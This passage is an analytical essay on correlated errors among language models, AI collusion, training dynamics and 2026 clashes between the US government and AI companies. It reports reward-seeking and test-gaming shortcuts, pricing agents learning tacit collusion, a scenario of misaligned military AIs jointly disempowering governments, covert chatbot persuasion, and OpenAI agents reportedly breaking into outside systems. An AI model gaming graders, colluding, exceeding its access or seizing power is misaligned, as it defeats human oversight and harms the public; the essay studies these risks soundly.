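*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It left out questions that either model got right, because two good models will agree on right answers anyway. On a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models gave the same wrong answer in 60% of these cases, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so in 42% of cases, compared with 13% by chance.

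Models from the same company were more alike, but accurate models also made more similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found the same trend with a measure that also used the probability each model gave to every answer. It also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, and that a weaker model is less useful for training a stronger one if the two are alike.

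Some of this agreement is harmless. A badly worded question can mislead people as well as models, so human checkers aren't fully independent either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven companies read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so by the formula the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on this and two similar tests.

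When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong in about one case in 5,000. Choosing the best model from each company didn't help, because the best models tended to get the same sentences wrong. People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. The panel, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also old by late-2026 standards.

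Newer work points the same way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 openly available models on how often two of them accept the same false claim. If the first model accepts a share *p* of false claims and the second a share *q*, the share that both accept is

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

When two models each accept 10% of false claims, 1% of them would get past both models if their errors were independent, but 4.2% would if their errors had a correlation of 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would cut this to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while the correlation stayed at 0.36 would cut it to 2.0%.

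When Gorbett and colleagues judged the models by their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. An organisation that buys its AI auditor from a different company may therefore get less protection than it expects, and might do better with a more accurate auditor.

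Copies of one model also tend to make the same errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten copies of a model bet on forecasting questions. Their errors correlated at about 0.68, which made the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and their market was right less often (67.6%) than a single copy working alone (70.2%). The title attributes this to preference training, in which developers reward the kinds of answers people like. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of different models correlated even more strongly, at 0.77.

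### Evidence that models differ

A correlation of 0.4 is still well below 1, and at least one model in a large group usually gets the answer right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on the Colombian legal system. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it is hard to know which model to believe.

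Multiple-choice tests also overstate a group's reliability, because one of 15 models may be right by luck. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 leading models on several kinds of test. The models almost never all failed on a multiple-choice question, but they sometimes all failed on mathematics and programming problems without answer options. On those problems, they all failed 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs of models suggested. The same science questions could show either pattern, depending only on whether the models saw a list of answers. The open-ended results matter more to anyone relying on at least one of many systems being sound, because real decisions seldom come with a list of options.

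Researchers also disagree about how similar models' answers are when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, reported that models from different companies give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. In their best-known example, the responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked this example in four ways and found no collapse into two clusters. They also objected that Jiang's team had compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests, which would make any two metaphors about time look alike. Some similarity remained after a fairer comparison, but different prompts reliably produced more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the reported hivemind is real.

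### A shared taste for AI writing

Models may also share a bias against people. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose between products, and between scientific papers, using descriptions written by either a person or a model. The models mostly preferred the model-written descriptions. Laurito and colleagues also recorded people's choices to check whether those descriptions were simply better. They warn that AI agents that hire or buy could discriminate against humans in general.

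*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the results and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. The models seem to like a style, whoever produces it, rather than favour their own kind. That is less sinister than loyalty, and a person could get round it by having an AI write their application. But everyone would then need an AI to be judged fairly by another AI, and a shop that switched to a different AI buyer would probably find the same preference.

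The experiment used text written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are both long out of date. It also doesn't show that models would side with other AI systems on matters more important than product descriptions.

### From shared habits to joint action

Two AI systems might act together in two ways. Similar training could give them the same habits, so that they do the same thing at the same time without any contact. They could also collude, each doing its part because it expects the other to do the same. Collusion can happen between systems that have little in common, and systems that get the same exam question wrong are not colluding just because their errors match.

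Finance already offers an example of how shared habits could lead separate AI systems to act together. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examines separate AI models whose trading signals lean the same way, and cites evidence that trading in hard-to-value firms became more one-sided after the launch of ChatGPT. If a thousand funds sell the same share on the same morning because their models interpret the news the same way, the price falls as it would if the funds had agreed to sell.

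Training may spread more worrying habits too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a method from population genetics to predict which habits reinforcement learning will strengthen. Under this method, the rate at which a behaviour spreads is proportional to how common it already is, multiplied by how far it scores above average. A shortcut that appears in 20% of attempts therefore spreads 20 times as fast at first as an equally rewarding one that appears in 1%. A related formula predicted fairly well how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 training runs. If rival companies start with models trained on much the same internet text and reward much the same things, they may strengthen the same shortcuts without copying each other.

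The habit that most concerns safety researchers is reward-seeking, which grew during the training of o3 described earlier. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to ask when it would win out over ordinary skill. In each training task, the expected reward is

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *L*.

*p* is the chance that the model reasons about how the grader will score it, *S* is its average score when it does, and *L* is its average score when it relies on task-specific skills. Training raises *p* when *S* is higher than *L*, but it also raises both scores, so *L* can catch up with *S*.

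Suppose a company has a budget of 1,000 practice attempts for training a model. If they all involve one kind of task, the model can become very good at that task. If the company spreads them evenly over 100 kinds, the model practises each specialised skill only ten times, but it practises working out what the grader rewards in all 1,000 attempts. More varied training therefore favours this general habit, provided that the habit carries over from one task to another better than the specialised skills do. It favours useful general skills such as arithmetic in the same way.

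Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns this kind of reasoning into a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. This matters for designs that rely on many AI systems because the leading companies all want general-purpose agents, which need varied training. Their systems could therefore end up with the same strategy even if the companies share no code.

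Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as only one of a family of motives that could do well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models do routinely take unintended shortcuts to score well, such as writing code that passes only the known tests, though not yet in a very coherent way.

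Two reward-seekers also don't necessarily have the same interests. If a grader rewards one model for finding another's mistakes, the first has an incentive to report them. If the grader rewards both when a project finishes on time, they share an incentive to hide a fault. Whether AI systems act independently may therefore depend as much on how people score them as on who built them.

### Collusion

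The clearest evidence of tacit collusion comes from pricing. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and nobody told them to collude, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also learned to punish a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually raising them again.

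Two AI sellers can each work out that keeping prices high earns more, without exchanging messages or sharing a design. Suppose each pays 10 dollars for an item that 100 customers will buy every day for up to 18 dollars. If both charge 18, they split the customers and each makes 400 dollars a day. If one charges 17, it takes every customer and makes 700 dollars that day. But if the other then cuts its price to 12 and the first has to match it, each makes only 100 dollars a day from then on. After three days, the seller that cut its price first has made 900 dollars instead of 1,200.

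Calvano's programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly arrived at high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices were. These simulations had very few sellers, and a real market may have new competitors and suspicious regulators. But the simulations show that harmless-looking instructions to make a profit can be enough to produce high prices.

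Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divide the risks from many interacting AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two delivery fleets miscoordinate if they block the same street even though both want traffic to move, while two military systems that escalate a dispute are in conflict. Agents that understand and trust one another better would have fewer accidents and wars, but would also find it easier to collude against people.

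According to Cotra, companies in the United States and China will probably train their military AI systems in broadly similar ways as armies come to depend on AI to protect them from other countries' AI. In the extreme case where both systems turn out to be severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, as happens in the scenario *AI 2027*. Even if one system's goal were to acquire computing power and the other's were something quite different, both could achieve more by dividing the world between them than by serving their governments.

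Enemies have cooperated against their commanders' wishes before. In quiet parts of the Western Front in the First World War, British and German soldiers often avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. Generals broke up these truces by ordering raids and moving units. But the soldiers only wanted to survive and didn't try to overthrow anyone.

A joint takeover would be much harder. The two systems would need to communicate, or at least predict each other, and each would have to trust a partner that might betray it. Suppose a system values loyal service at 10, a successful takeover at 50 and a failed one at 0. It should join only if it thinks the plot has more than a 20% chance of success. If its government credibly offered it a reward it valued at 25 for exposing the plot, it would need more than a 50% chance. Competition authorities use the same idea when they give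 immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. But the offer works only if the AI believes it and the government still has the power to deliver the reward.

### Few suppliers, many products

A country might have thousands of AI products and still rely on very few models. Three companies supply the most capable public models, and many other companies build products on models they didn't make. If 20 services run on three models whose errors correlate at 0.4, and all services on the same model make the same mistakes, the 20 services are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones, the same number as the three models alone.

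Even a careful buyer may not know what the products have in common. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

They also simulated a job market with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model and the same job description, 75% would get none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so agreement between firms isn't always a mistake. But when one model misjudges an applicant, the models at other firms may make the same mistake.

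### What would make AI systems more different

Buyers could start by choosing models that fail in different ways. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a method for choosing a group of models that accounts for correlated errors. Suppose two models each accept 5% of false claims, and their errors correlate at 0.5. Then 2.6% of false claims will get past both. If a buyer replaces one of them with a weaker model that accepts 15% of false claims, but whose errors correlate with the other's at only 0.1, the figure falls to 1.5%. If the weaker model accepts 30%, the figure is 2.5%, almost the same as for the original pair. A weaker model may also flag more true claims as false, and someone has to review those false alarms.

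Developers could also train several models so that they don't all fail on the same cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives a formal objective for this. This approach would suit a company that wants several monitors for its own agents. Rival companies would have to share a good deal about their models to use it together, which could make the models more alike in other ways.

Giving models different starting points may also help make them more different from each other. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes how reinforcement learning can make a model's common habits more common, so models that begin with different habits might become even more different. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) reports 60 training runs in which a small model chose its own rewards. All the runs began with the same model and used the same questions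 in the same order, but they produced noticeably different characters, including a party loyalist and a self-described guardian angel of China. This was a toy project, and no company would want to sell most of the resulting models. Commercial training pushes models towards what customers will pay for. A company that avoided the data its rivals use could also end up with a worse model, because better data has been a large source of progress.

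Some checks don't need another language model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) warns that 21 investment agents running on one model could amount to "a single hidden bet", and suggests adding different models and conventional rule-based programs. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking two models about opposite claims, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share a mistake, and an inspector can detect it without knowing arithmetic. But the test misses models that consistently give the same wrong answer.

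People are the most obvious independent checkers, but they are slow and expensive, and they stop being independent if they ask the same AI for advice. Other measures against collusion also have drawbacks. Limiting contact between AI systems would make collusion harder, but it would also prevent useful cooperation. Supporting more AI companies would give buyers more choice, but it could also intensify competition between the companies.

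Making AI systems more different from one another doesn't always make people safer. Independence helps when one aligned system can stop the others' mistakes, as when several auditors check a bank. But where a single misaligned system could kill everyone, as in the earlier example of a released disease, people would be safer if the 20 systems were either all aligned or all misaligned.

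## Can human institutions keep AI power in check?

People don't pick up most of the habits that AI systems acquire in training, so courts, parliaments and voters could catch mistakes that all the systems share. But they can do this only while governments still answer to the public, people still form their own opinions, and someone can still make companies and presidents obey the law.

### Do states serve people they don't need?

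Oil states are the closest thing to a test of the intelligence curse, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens much. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after Ross controlled for income and other differences. Governments can also use oil money to buy support and spend more on police and soldiers.

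The comparison doesn't prove that oil was the cause. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil countries may have differed from others long before anyone found oil there. They followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for growing resource income to make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that looking at such a long period obscured a change in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. Oil seemed to hold back democracy only after those takeovers, once the state received most of the money.

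The economist Kevin Tsui studied oil's effect on democracy using the size of oil discoveries, which depends partly on luck. In 2011 he estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after three decades. The evidence suggests that oil does some harm to democracy, but not inevitably, since Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

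If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the money from AI. Private companies now earn most of it, and governments still depend mainly on taxpayers. A state that owned the AI industry, or depended on taxes from a few companies, would look more like an oil state. AI could be worse than oil in one way, because it could do citizens' jobs as well as fund the government. Oil states still need teachers, builders and soldiers, though many hire them from abroad.

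*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews a different explanation, that rich people may accept democracy more readily if they can move their wealth abroad, because this limits how heavily voters can tax them. The owners of an oil field can't move it, so they have more reason to fear elections. AI fits this theory less neatly, because a company can quickly copy a model to another country but can't quickly move a data centre and its power supply.

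The history of conscription supports the same conclusion as the evidence from oil. Von Knebel cites research showing that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when rulers needed millions of soldiers and had to offer them something in return. Britain gave the vote to all adult men and many women in 1918. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

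But wars also bring tax rises, revolutions and defeated governments, so the effect of conscription is hard to isolate. Military service didn't always bring the vote. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet Southern states kept most of them from voting until 1965. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without a war or a draft. Von Knebel acknowledges that modern democracy is too recent, and the samples too small, for firm general conclusions.

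Rights can also outlast the need that helped create them. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took away anyone's vote. This is the best historical reason to doubt that democracy would end as soon as machines replaced soldiers. But both governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers. AI could remove all these needs within a few decades, and no democracy has been through that. Democracies can also fail for other reasons. In one study that von Knebel cites, only about a fifth of the democracies that began sliding towards autocracy avoided complete breakdown.

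For now, employers need most people. Even in call centres, which chatbots should affect early, employment has fallen only slightly. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. At about 2% a year, halving the number of jobs would take about 35 years, though the decline could easily speed up.

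What happens to workers who leave may matter more. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of those who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. AI may well affect those jobs next. But the Philippines is still hiring. Its contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association, as reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026). Workers there, and in most other industries, still have some leverage they could use to secure lasting rights.

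### Can AI capture public judgement?

A vote gives people little power if someone else can decide how they use it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The AI therefore changed what people did as well as what they told researchers.

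Covert persuasion was much less effective. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla describe an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot secretly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

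Hackenburg and colleagues asked whether AI persuades better than human experts, while Velez and colleagues asked whether it can persuade people without their noticing. Together, the studies suggest that AI is most persuasive when it argues at length with someone who is paying attention. An AI that hides its attempt to persuade has to wait for the right subject to come up, and it can't argue insistently without being noticed. Nobody has shown that the effect of hidden persuasion grows steadily, but if it did, it would take more than three years to match the effect of one open conversation.

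Covert persuasion could still matter because it can reach more people. Suppose 60% of voters use a chatbot that secretly shifts their views by 1 point, while only 3% agree to an open conversation that shifts theirs by 21 points. Averaged over all voters, both methods move opinion by about 0.6 points. That could decide a close election if votes followed opinions, but a person's view on one economic policy often doesn't change their vote. A chatbot might also sway people more on unfamiliar subjects than on ones where they already have a view.

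Open persuasion is easier to answer, because the other side can use AI too. If two parties have equally good systems, much of the systems' effect may cancel out, as it does with rival advertising. The danger is greater if one party has a much better system, or if the company that supplies both gives one of them worse arguments. Public judgement therefore depends partly on who controls the strongest models.

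Governments are also starting to supply chatbots. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump unveiled America.gov, a chatbot that helps people use government services. Velez and colleagues' results suggest that such a system would struggle to change people's politics by slipping in arguments. It could do more harm by leaving out information, such as by never telling people that they can appeal a decision, but neither experiment tested that.

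### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Events in 2026 offer more direct evidence of who can restrain whom. In autumn 2025 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to let the military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

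According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree on 24 February. If it refused, his department would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

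Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military work. But Hegseth's department allowed itself up to six months to replace Claude, which was supporting American operations in Iran at the time, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. Needing months to replace Claude meant the department was already somewhat dependent on Anthropic.

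The company had little control over the military in return. Its two bans were terms in a contract, and it couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, or alter or switch off a model once the military had it. Its real power was to refuse to sell, which is limited when rivals are willing to sell instead. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Some OpenAI and Google employees later supported Anthropic in court, though their employers were competing for the same business.

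Courts only partly restrained the government. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures in March, but Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* notes that the Pentagon remained free to choose other contractors. On 27 August the same court ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. The court pointed out that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, an official had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

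The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, which sends disputes to a different court. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld that designation on 25 September. They held that the department had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions. They also noted that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from doing some tasks that government users requested. The California court had examined one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and found that it was a minor problem with a commercial model and that Anthropic had worked to fix it.

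The industry association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeal ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk. If refusing a contract term can make a company a supply chain risk, other companies have a strong reason to accept whatever terms the government wants. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

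### A letter that withdrew two models

In June the government showed that it could act against a company much faster. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing system. Just Security pointed out that the president couldn't lawfully have created one without a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress.

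On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under the export control rules, requiring a licence before any foreigner could use the Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers the same day.

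On 26 June the department restored selected organisations' access to Mythos 5, noting that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Both models returned fully on 1 July, after 19 days. The administration pressured OpenAI into limiting a release without needing to send a letter. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted, though it objected to making this the normal procedure, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

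There were reasons for concern, since these models are unusually good at exploiting software flaws, but few people had a say in the decision. A senior Commerce official told a congressional committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed it and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Congress could ask questions only after the decision was made. The administration reportedly finished its release framework in August but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

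Critics on the right and left made similar objections. The James Madison Institute warned that a government that can delay a company's product can demand concessions, including limits on what the AI may say. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the administration was continuing its feud with Anthropic. That suspicion is hard to confirm or rule out, which is a good reason to publish the rules.

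### A company's pause and a "morally binding" promise

AI companies sometimes halt their own work. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It has also introduced a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

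The pause was a real restraint, because it delayed a leading company by 11 days in a close race. But nobody outside OpenAI could have ordered it, and a company can't stop activity it hasn't detected. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that an outside laboratory, Transluce, discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of two US government bodies. OpenAI learned in August that another agent had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

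On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The companies agreed to introduce internal controls, assign a team to prevent unintended break-ins, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

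An auditor who found that a company's models kept escaping from their test environments would report this to the company's own directors. The directors could stop the work, but Görgen points out that no public authority would receive the report or could punish the company for ignoring it. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, by Duball, identifies lawsuits as a growing risk for companies in the meantime. OpenAI already faces one over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But courts usually make companies pay only after the harm has happened, and money could not undo a catastrophe.

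On the day he signed the commitment, Trump also said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. Three months earlier, his administration had withdrawn two of the world's best models. Companies therefore had no clear rules from either the commitment, which was weak, or the government, which was strong enough that they had to please it.

### Proposals to slow down, and an election

Many people inside the companies want firmer limits. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July signed by more than 1,100 AI company employees, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Revell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that Altman also named loss of control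 over AI and concentration of power as the two main dangers.

Amodei set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law he proposes would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's latest internal models arrived only a month or two apart, so a wait this long could slow that pace considerably. Amodei opposes a general pause.

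David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. This is a reasonable worry, because a company with many lawyers can cope with assessments that might ruin a small rival. A confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress gave critics another reason to be suspicious. Under the bill, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. After *Politico* published the bill in October, Anthropic promised to rewrite a clause that would have overridden some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

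Pacing also depends on rivals abroad, who could use a 90-day wait to catch up. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he didn't want to cooperate much because America was ahead.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will control them from January 2027. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Congress could use these, without the president's agreement, to make companies hand over documents and officials explain the secret release framework.

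Laws usually keep power in check. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged after the US midterms that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress to override his veto. The industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups that favoured safety did well, which shows that money alone couldn't buy a particular AI policy. But AI apparently decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the election doesn't show that the public chose one.

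### Who restrains the government?

The events of June are strong evidence that a government can stop an AI company. With one letter, the government forced Anthropic's best models off the market in a day, even though the company was among the leaders in a technology the government badly wanted. This counts against the fear that AI companies are already too powerful to control.

The letter, however, controlled who could use the models and did not forbid Anthropic's American staff from using them to build better ones. If a company became dangerous through systems it kept to itself, withdrawing its products would do little good. The government would need to know what was happening inside the company, which is why Amodei's proposals for resident evaluators and control over training matter more than another export rule.

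The same events also support the fear that the executive branch could become too powerful. Anthropic nearly lost every customer that worked with the armed forces because it refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Hegseth replied that unelected technology executives shouldn't have a veto over military decisions. He had a point, since nobody votes for Anthropic's directors. But if no company may refuse, only the law limits what a president can do with AI, and Amodei argued that the law hasn't caught up with the technology. Safeguards that rely on companies refusing illegal or dangerous orders would also protect much less against a coup.

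These events don't amount to a coup, because the courts heard Anthropic's case, one of them ruled against the president, and voters changed the majority in Congress. But these checks were slow. The first injunction took about a month, and the final ruling in California took six. If AI capability doubles every three months, it quadruples in six months.

Keeping AI power in check takes more than a government that can stop its companies, as China shows. Segal writes that the Communist Party is clearly in command there, even though companies' interests sometimes differ from the state's. A Chinese AI company is therefore unlikely to overpower the government, but citizens can't vote the government out. In the United States, Segal finds no stable balance between companies and the state.

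A government that has to prove its case in court before stopping a dangerous AI model may act too late, but if it needs no proof, it can use the same power to punish its critics. A possible compromise is a short emergency stop that expires unless a judge renews it. American courts already use temporary restraining orders, which normally expire after 14 days if the judge issued them without hearing the other side. The judge would need access to technical experts who worked for neither the company nor the president. Published criteria for stopping a model would also help, because a court could check whether the government applied them equally to companies it favors.

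### The European case for contesting and leaving

European law protects people and organisations differently, by giving them ways to challenge AI decisions and change suppliers. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that problems arise when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, and its decisions are opaque and can't be reviewed, and that a company's size alone doesn't violate anyone's rights. This is close to Pettit's idea of domination, since it concerns what a provider can do unchecked.

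Several EU laws deal with parts of the problem. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people some protection when a machine alone makes an important decision about them, such as refusing a loan, and this includes the right to have a person look at the case. The AI Act requires certain organisations to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before using it. The Digital Markets Act places duties on the largest online platforms without waiting for a regulator to prove harm. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor.

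A customer's right to leave can limit an AI supplier's power, especially when switching is cheap. Suppose a bank would have to spend 12 million euros to rebuild its systems around another company's AI. Over a five-year contract, its current supplier could charge up to 2.4 million euros a year more than a rival before switching would save the bank money. If common technical standards cut the cost of switching to 2 million euros, the supplier could overcharge by only 400,000 euros a year, and it would have less power to impose other terms the bank disliked.

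Marciniak admits these protections have gaps. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds public authorities when they apply EU law, but it generally doesn't bind private companies directly. A customer may also be choosing among ten AI products that all run on one company's cloud or chips. Marciniak therefore wants public bodies to buy only AI they can inspect and replace, and wants Europe to provide more computing power for universities and regulators.

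*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) argues that such a fight could not have taken this form in Europe, but European law doesn't bind the US Commerce Department. When Anthropic switched off Mythos and Fable on 12 June, European customers lost them too. A hospital with a legal right to change suppliers could have moved to another American model, but Washington could have withdrawn that one in the same way. An open-weight model that the hospital had already downloaded would have kept working, although the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind.
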